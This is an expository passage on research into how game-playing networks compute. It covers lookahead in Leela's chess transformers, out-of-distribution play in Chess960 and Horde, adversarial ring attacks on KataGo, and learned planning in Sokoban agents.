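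## Inside Leela's network: lookahead without a full search

Puzzle scores can't show whether a network calculates, so several groups have looked for calculation inside Leela's networks. Most of this work is on T82, the 15-layer transformer whose policy reached 2,292 in the ChessBench tournament. T82 is a distilled policy because, according to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers trained it to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier network. If T82 looks ahead, it presumably learned to because lookahead helped it predict those results.

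T82 keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in every layer. A move's final score depends on only two lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might similarly store information about *future* moves in the lists for the squares where the pieces will land.

### A knight sacrifice and three tests

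In one of their positions, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. A player who calculates chooses the knight move because the rook will give checkmate on h4 two turns later.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that T82 solves and a smaller Leela network doesn't. This removed many puzzles in which the right move looks natural, but it also left a set dominated by sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

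Their first test was *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the board, in this example on h6, that made the right move much less attractive, and ran the network on both versions. They then ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the right move became less probable, the network was using information stored on that square in that layer. To avoid picking up simple patterns, they chose changes that had a large effect on T82's output but little effect on the smaller network's.

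In the example, h6 matters most in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 near the end. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

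The second test was *ablation*, which means switching off a component. Each layer of T82 has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). When the researchers set that connection to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

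They also found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute which squares it attacks from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move and blocked the information these heads passed on from that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or information from a random square, had little effect.

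Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the network's activations and the first move's landing square. It was right in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

The probe shows that T82 represents the third move, and the interventions show that its choice of first move depends on information stored at the square where the third move will land. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply, the second move, had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious.

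### Calculation or a longer pattern?

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' forum post about the work offered another explanation, that the network has learned patterns several moves long. In one familiar pattern, the knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. A network that recognized this pattern could propose the knight move without working through the moves that follow. But it would still have to detect that the rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would still change its output, and a probe could still find the rook move.

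The three tests can't rule this out. Still, a pattern of this kind uses information about a future state, so it counts as lookahead in the broad sense. The disagreement is about how general the mechanism is. A procedure for following moves should also work on new combinations of familiar moves, which a stored pattern may not cover.

Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found some evidence for each view. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere, as in the knight example. It also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in the rest. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. This looks more like a collection of specialized mechanisms than a general procedure.

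But the same head also responds when that arrangement occurs in moves three to five instead of one to three. A pattern tied to the first three moves wouldn't do this, so at least part of the mechanism works at more than one depth.

How far ahead the network looks also depends on the position. Patching the fifth move's landing square has a strong effect when each of the player's first two moves is followed by a capture on the same square, but almost none when the fifth move is itself a recapture. A probe for the seventh move does only somewhat better than it does on a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's lookahead. These are half-moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. A newer Leela policy starts missing many forced mates at about that length. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated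 pattern matching.

### Several lines at once

A search has to consider more than one line. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. The network therefore holds and uses information about both lines in a single pass.

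The network could produce this result without comparing the two lines. It could work out each line separately, with the two affecting each other only when the output stage turns scores into probabilities. The probabilities of all legal moves must sum to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate strengthens the others. Cruz's closer look at the layer-12 head supports this simpler explanation. When both lines had the arrangement the head responds to, it passed information along each line independently.

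Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela transformer. They decomposed its activations into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as a square where the player's queen could give checkmate. They switched features off to find the 100 that most influenced each of the network's two most likely moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of their combined entries. When the network strongly preferred one move, they shared only about three. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features on the same list by an average of 67%, and features on the other move's list by 2%.

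So the network computes its candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this because each move's final score depends on the squares the piece moves from and to. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features become concentrated on those squares in the later layers.

They also examined the mate in one to which BT4 gives a probability of only 28.8%. White's queen mates by taking a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects the queen. The network does use the relevant facts, since the probability fell to 9.3% when the researchers made it register h7 as defended by Black's rook. The obstacle was White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing that pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, and leaving it in place but switching off the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect.

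Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrates defensive considerations connected with the pawn, and so favours a more conservative move. The pawn's effect is clear, but this explanation is less certain. When they altered the features thought to represent these considerations, the move probabilities changed by only two to four percentage points, and the evidence comes from a single position. Even so, a search that tried the queen capture would find that it ends the game, so the pawn on g2 could not mislead it.

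### Winning moves that the last layer drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* documents thousands of cases in which T82 favours a winning move partway through its computation and then drops it. The researchers used the *logit lens*, which takes the activations after a given layer, leaves out what the later layers would have contributed, and passes the result to the output stage. This gives a complete policy for every layer, which can be used to play chess. The policies' ratings rise from 351 before the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last.

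The researchers call a puzzle *forgotten* if the policy at some earlier layer plays the whole solution correctly but the final policy doesn't. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played.

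That condition means the network would have played the rest of the solution correctly if it had found the first move. A sacrifice can be a bad choice for a player who is likely to go wrong afterwards, as the example of the three exact moves showed, but that doesn't justify the network's mistake here.

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68%, the network replaced the right move with a quiet one, roughly a move that doesn't capture or give check. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

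To check whether faulty lookahead explained the failures, the researchers repeated the three tests and found the mechanism working much as it does when the network succeeds. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and they judged lookahead to be present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way. Cutting the single connection in the layer-12 head again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

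Lookahead may not have found the winning move in every case, because with so many intermediate policies, some will reach the solution by luck or a simple rule of thumb. The researchers therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which lookahead was present and the right move ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the layer-12 connection removed the move from first place in 30% of them. Cutting a similar connection in the next layer as well raised this to 44%, compared with 7.5% when they cut other strong connections in the same two heads. The 30% and 44% are minimum figures because the information may have other routes, so lookahead was necessary in at least a large minority of these puzzles.

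### A preference for safety

To find out what displaced the winning moves, the researchers measured what each layer's policy favours. For a property c of the position, such as the safety of the player's king, they calculated

preference for c = Σ p(a) · [c(after move a) − c(now)]

where p(a) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move a. The values of c came from the handwritten evaluation in an old version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

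The researchers then *steered* the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations just before the last layer, chosen to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

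This is good evidence that a preference for safety suppresses winning moves, but weaker evidence that steering always uncovers a solution the network has already found. The published percentages imply that no layer had solved about 240 of the 519 gained puzzles. A general push towards aggression would solve some puzzles without lookahead. The researchers tested whether the threat scores merely mark checks, captures and sacrifices, and found that this explains only part of the effect.

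The last layer improves play overall, adding about 600 rating points. In the solved puzzles, it raises the median probability of the right move from 47% to 80%. Playing cautiously presumably helps in most positions.

### What a search does with the same network

The search that T82 learned to imitate almost always preferred the right move to the safe ones, so the training objective doesn't explain T82's preference for safe moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced T82's training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles. T82's own median probability for the move was 16%, down from 26% before the last layer.

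So if these positions had come up in training, T82 would have learned from the labels to play the winning move. They most likely never did, and the network applied a preference that suits ordinary positions to unusual ones. This error in generalizing from the training data fits the mismatch in positions that Miłosz and colleagues describe.

A very small amount of search corrects many of the errors. The researchers ran the full Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles with different node limits and counted how often it played the right first move. They also tested a version that took its policy from just before the last layer.

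| Search nodes | Normal policy | Policy before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the normal policy misses it. With eight nodes, the engine already finds more than half of the moves using the same network.

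T82's value estimates would often have been enough to find the right move without a tree search. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, T82 gave the player a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy chose. Comparing the estimates for every legal move should identify the right one almost as often, although a third move could occasionally score highest. The figure would probably be lower for missed puzzles in general, because this set contains only solutions that the network can complete.

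The value estimates also give a clue about what happens inside the network. The table below compares T82's estimated chance of winning in the puzzle position with its estimate after the right move and with the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by how likely the policy is to play that move.

| | In the puzzle position | Average over the policy's moves | After the right move |
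|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |

A search that had found the best line would value the position by that line, so its estimate would be close to the last column. T82's estimate is closer to the average over its policy's moves, and in solved puzzles it is below that average. In the forgotten puzzles, more than half of the average comes from the right move, even though the policy gives that move only 17% of its probability. The rest comes mostly from moves that draw or lose. If the network internally picks the best of several futures, the result isn't reaching its value estimate.

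### Does it count as search?

There is strong evidence that T82 represents and uses future moves, at least in tactical positions, but much weaker evidence that it evaluates alternative lines and selects among them. Still, those who believe the network does search have several good replies.

One reply is that a network doesn't need to examine its candidates in turn. It can work out several lines in parallel, as the results for T82 and BT4 suggest, and give each first move a score. The output stage then selects the move with the highest score. This reply would succeed if each score measured how well the line turns out, but the forgotten puzzles suggest that the scores often don't. In those puzzles, the network represents the winning continuation and rates the resulting position highly once it is on the board, yet it gives the first move a low score. In the mate in one, the score depended heavily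 on a pawn that had no bearing on the result.

The network's failures on the forgotten puzzles don't prove that it does no search, because real searches fail in the same way. Leela's own engine misses 46% of these puzzles when limited to eight nodes, because it relies on the same policy to choose what to examine. A small internal search with a strong bias towards safe moves could make the same mistakes. The failures do show that if the network does search, the search often fails to determine the move. The puzzles were selected from the network's failures, so they are weak evidence about how it finds the moves it gets right.

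The lack of evidence for a selection loop may also reflect which experiments people have run. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles with a single best line, where there was little to compare. In the forum post presenting the work, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, and mentions anecdotal evidence that was hard to turn into a systematic experiment. But Jenner also describes an alternative that would look similar from outside. The network could follow one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a move that generally seems safe, which would be lookahead but arguably not search.

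T82 runs through its 15 layers only once, which leaves little room for a loop that runs many times. The recurrent networks that play Sokoban, by contrast, can repeat their computation. In the puzzles that depend on T82's layer-12 head, information about the third move reaches the first move's square with only two layers left, which is probably too few to choose another line based on the result and then follow that one too. The architecture would still allow the network to compare lines in parallel, but none of these experiments changed its estimate of one line's outcome to see whether its choice of move changed accordingly.

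Even if T82 makes comparisons in parallel, it might not be a mesa-optimizer, because the definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires the network to represent an objective explicitly. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and points out that it could work without representing the goal of winning. Jenner also thinks the network is quite unlikely to contain a search that someone could redirect towards a different goal.

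## Chess960, Horde and adversarial Go: play outside the training distribution

T82 rejected winning sacrifices in positions that its training games had probably never reached, and a few nodes of search corrected many of the mistakes. This fits the common claim that a distilled policy depends on the situations it trained on, while a search can work out new ones from the rules. But a situation can be new because the position is unfamiliar or because the goal has changed. In the stone game, a policy trained on piles of up to twenty might face a pile of 102 or the reversed rule about the last stone.

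Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested both kinds of change in chess. They trained a 270M-parameter transformer on the ChessBench positions to predict Stockfish's best move, the weakest of the three targets Ruoss and colleagues compared. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. The program plays the network's top choice out of 1,968 possible moves, even if it is illegal, so the tests also measure how well the network learned the rules.

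### Extra queens and shuffled pieces

Unfamiliarity alone lowered the network's accuracy only slightly. It fully solved 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles of the kind removed from training, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It made four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king.

The researchers also generated more extreme positions, in which White has up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a bare king. The network still moved legally 90% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time. By a rough count, White has 70 or 80 legal moves in an average position, so random legal moves would do about as well. Many of those moves must win, so a move outside the top ten isn't always a mistake. Even so, the network's knowledge of the rules carried over to these positions much better than its knowledge of strategy.

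Chess960 is a milder change that shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements and leaves the pawns and the goal unchanged. The network advanced the c2 or d2 pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 unfamiliar arrangements. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28% and varied its choice much more with the arrangement. The network seems to have carried over an opening habit from ordinary chess.

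Mészáros and colleagues measured playing strength by running a tournament for each game against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Every pair played 100 games.

| Game | Place out of six | Relative Elo | Score | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 | 61% | 99.9% |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 36% | 99.4% |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 15% | 96.0% |

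Each tournament's ratings average zero, so they can't be compared directly across games, and differences within a tournament are more useful. The network was 115 points stronger than level 2 in standard chess and 124 points weaker in Chess960, a swing of about 240 points. It did worse in Chess960 even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, which gave the pieces some time to reach more normal squares.

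So the transformer depended more on familiar positions than Stockfish did. The tournament doesn't show how much of the difference came from search, because Stockfish also has a different evaluator, part of which is a trained neural network. A cleaner experiment would have added search to the transformer.

Laskos, in the 2020 forum post *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, came closer to this by comparing a Leela network with its own search. The policy's top move matched the choice of a half-second search 80% of the time in ordinary openings and 47% in Chess960 openings. Laskos took this as a sign that the policy works like an opening book. But agreement between Stockfish 12's shallowest search and its half-second search also fell, from 44% to 22%, so much of the decline may come from the positions. Better evidence is that Leela at its minimum search depth performed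 more than 100 Elo points worse against other engines in Chess960 than in standard chess.

Results on Lichess seem to suggest the opposite. The transformer's rating was about 1,550 in standard chess with very short time limits and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. That is plausible, but the ratings are poor evidence for it because they come from separate pools and are based on only 100 games each. The opponents' average rating was also 1,572 in standard chess and 2,041 in Chess960. The transformer's 30% score in Chess960 would normally suggest a rating near 1,900 against opponents with that average, so their strength probably varied widely. The network is also a modest player at best, and a stronger one might adapt better.

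### Horde and the missing evaluator

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the normal pieces. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

The transformer won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper gives 76 wins as Black, but its game-by-game counts and the overall score of 15% show that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network copes better with the new goal than with the pawns. Black had the easier side, though, winning 61% of the games that the engines played against each other. It is fairer to compare the transformer with the weakest engine, level 0, when each played the four stronger ones:

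| Player | Wins as White (usual goal) | Wins as Black (new goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Level 0 engine | 11 of 200 | 54 of 200 |

As White, the transformer did at least as well as the engine, but as Black it won fewer than half as many games. This suggests that the new goal hurt its play more than the unfamiliar army did, though Black also faces positions unlike any in ordinary chess, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal. Some habits from ordinary chess still helped the transformer as Black, since capturing pieces is usually good in both games.

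Search alone doesn't solve this problem. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because White has no king for Black to checkmate. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a modified version that supports chess variants. Search can be used for a new goal only if someone supplies any new rules and an evaluator for that goal. The transformer has no separate evaluator to replace, and its input has no place to state a goal. It kept choosing moves suited to ordinary chess.

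### An opponent that looks for blind spots

Chess960 picks its unfamiliar positions at random, but an opponent can do more damage by steering the game towards the positions a program handles worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

The adversary is trained much like AlphaZero, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. During search, it samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. The attacker has to be able to run that network but doesn't need to see its weights.

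The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. When KataGo searched for eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%, although an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule against passing too early and trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second adversary found a weakness that search corrected far less well.

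| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's policy alone plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the adversary's win rates of 82% and 72% are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, so the difference between them could be chance. The drop from 97% is too large to be chance.

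The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every amateur. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, so even a reliable rating for a distilled policy does not guarantee how it will do against a particular opponent.

### Groups that form a ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

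The adversary first places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. Human players can easily see and avoid the danger, and they can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He or she also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

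The ring itself appears to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by a single stone, so the ring was closed on one and open on the other. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing partial totals from each point to its neighbours. This works for a group that branches, but in a ring the totals could keep circulating, and the network would then count the same liberties several times.

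Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points in this way, so the theory suggests trying a transformer. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained one from scratch by self-play. After further training, the adversary beat it in 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now mainly suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, the game results never correct the value estimate.

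### When search repeats the network's mistake

The formula that Grill and colleagues derived for visit shares helps explain why so much search achieves so little here. If every move has the same value Q, the formula reduces to

π(a) = P(a)

and the search returns the network's own preferences. Suppose the ring is in danger and only one move saves it. The policy gives that move a probability of 1%, and the value network rates the position after every move as a 99% win. Then 4,096 visits include about 41 for the saving move, and those visits don't make it look any better than the rest. The shares change only once the tree reaches positions in which the network recognizes the loss. That may be just before the capture, many moves away, and the search probably spends few visits on the attacking moves that lead there, because the network considers them harmless.

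In T82's forgotten puzzles, the value estimates nearly always favoured the winning move that the policy had missed, so a small search could often find it. Search is good at correcting a policy when the evaluator is right. In the Go attack, by contrast, the policy and the evaluator share an error, so the search has to get past that error before it can correct anything.

This also limits what the Chess960 result shows about search. Stockfish handled the shuffled pieces because its evaluator still gave useful scores in those positions. Search helps with unfamiliar positions, and it made KataGo harder to beat, but a search guided by a distilled network retains some of the network's errors.

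### Attempts to repair KataGo

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some self-play games that start from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of all games. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

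Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they trained a KataGo network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The table shows attacks on each network. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| KataGo network | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
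|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds, final adversary of the series | – | 42% at 65,536 |

After nine rounds, the network lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The new adversary in the table still learned to beat it, using less than 5% of the network's training computation. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the adversary first gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, which are normally strong, efficient connections, and a ring later forms.

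The drop from 81% to 4% shows a limit of the new adversary's attack more than the strength of the defence, because that adversary's training had stalled against deeper searches. A moderate search had not fixed the blind spot. In the last row of the table, another adversary won 42% of its games against the same network with sixteen times as much search. Every win rate in the table depends on the attack used, so a better attacker might exceed it.

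Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. An adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing, in a place where the rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 it needs to be superhuman. It won far fewer games when KataGo searched more.

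Changing the network's design may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on human games. In tests based on 24 of the adversary's recorded games, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. But they didn't train a new adversary against their design, and KataGo's defences had also held up well until new adversaries were trained against them.

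In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Whether a ring survives depends on its liberties, its eyes, the groups around it and how these interact, so there are far too many combinations to add examples of each by hand. Wu says that people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, while the network needs examples of nearly every variation.

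## Sokoban: a network that learned to plan without being taught by search

In most of the chess, Go and Hex experiments, the network learned from a search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to solve puzzles with no search at any stage. The network received no model of the rules and no examples of good moves, only points for making progress. Other researchers have since found plans inside networks of this kind.

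### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The researchers used small levels with an eight-by-eight open area, four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but never pull it, so a box in a corner stays there for good. A careless push can also block a passage that another box will need later. Many mistakes are permanent, and they may not show until dozens of moves afterwards.

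A program generated 900,000 different training levels. Guez and colleagues also made a "medium" set of levels that a small trained network had failed ten times in a row, and a "hard" set that a stronger network had failed in the same way. The player earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The network learned from these points with a policy gradient method, from the family that includes REINFORCE.

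The standard version of the network, called DRC for "deep repeated ConvLSTM", has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares, the layer below and the current picture of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, using the same weights each time. It also keeps its numbers from one move to the next, so a calculation can continue while the agent is walking. The design has no component that represents a tree of moves.

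### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and preferred tests that such a network could pass. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time.

The table shows the percentage of unseen ordinary levels that different networks solved after two amounts of training.

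| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates futures with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (tree-shaped network) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (built around a planning algorithm) | 12% | 56% |

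The three networks with planning machinery built in, I2A, ATreeC and VIN, all finished behind ordinary convolutional networks.

DRC also generalized well. After training on only 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5 percentage points fewer new levels than training levels. The difference was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and no repetition. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the full network's performance dropped by 3.5%, while an earlier study had reported a 34% drop for I2A.

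To test whether extra computing time helps, the experimenters held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept computing. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve with the extra time.

Search could still solve levels that the network couldn't. A nine-layer DRC solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours.

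These results rule out memorized solutions, but even the gains from extra time don't establish planning by themselves.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels, and looked for a plan in its activations. They guessed that the network would store the plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as an option for both.

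A probe given a three-by-three patch of activations from the middle layer had an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94 (1 is perfect) on each of the four push directions, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for a probe given the same patch of the raw board. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, from one to ten, but did only slightly better with the activations than with the raw board. The plan therefore resembles a map marked with push directions more than an ordered list of moves.

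The researchers then watched the arrows develop. In some levels a route grew forward from a box, in others it grew backward from a target, and often several routes grew at once. The network sometimes began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. This improvement, averaged over 1,000 levels, is stronger evidence than the individual examples, which they selected.

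To test whether the network used the arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short route and a long one for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. They altered the activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to place one arrow at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took its long route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed the box along its long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of attempts on average. The researchers had marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest.

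These were simple, handmade levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on hard levels, using a DRC trained for longer. Changing a box's arrow redirected the push as intended 49% of the time. Changes that would have trapped the box often failed. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own arrows had much less effect, so the plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes.

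The box arrows also correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually produced a better one and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected it was gaining time to plan. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

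On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a poor plan has more room to improve, but the researchers also ran experiments. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents often waited instead of circling.

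The extra time helps mostly by preventing premature pushes. In levels that the network solved only with six extra thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one of the researchers' examples, the network without extra time moved another box first, then pushed box A so that it blocked box B from its target. With extra time, it started with A and left room for B.

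Training could produce this behaviour without the network representing that it needs time. Finishing a level earns 10 points and each step loses 0.1, so a policy that walks around harmlessly until its plan is settled can earn more reward overall. A probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle did poorly, which fits this explanation.

### How a route grows and dies back

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the planning to particular weights in their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's 96 *channels* (32 in each of three layers) is a map with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent parts of a route. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on squares from which a box will be pushed to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the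 other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Some weights detect boxes and targets and start a route by activating a few squares beside them. Other weights extend the route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it.

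Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route. The weights that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a failed one, weakening it until an alternative can replace it. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at every square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Separate long-term channels hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead and are not subject to this inhibition. They let the network store the information that one box will cross a square to the right and another must later go down from it.

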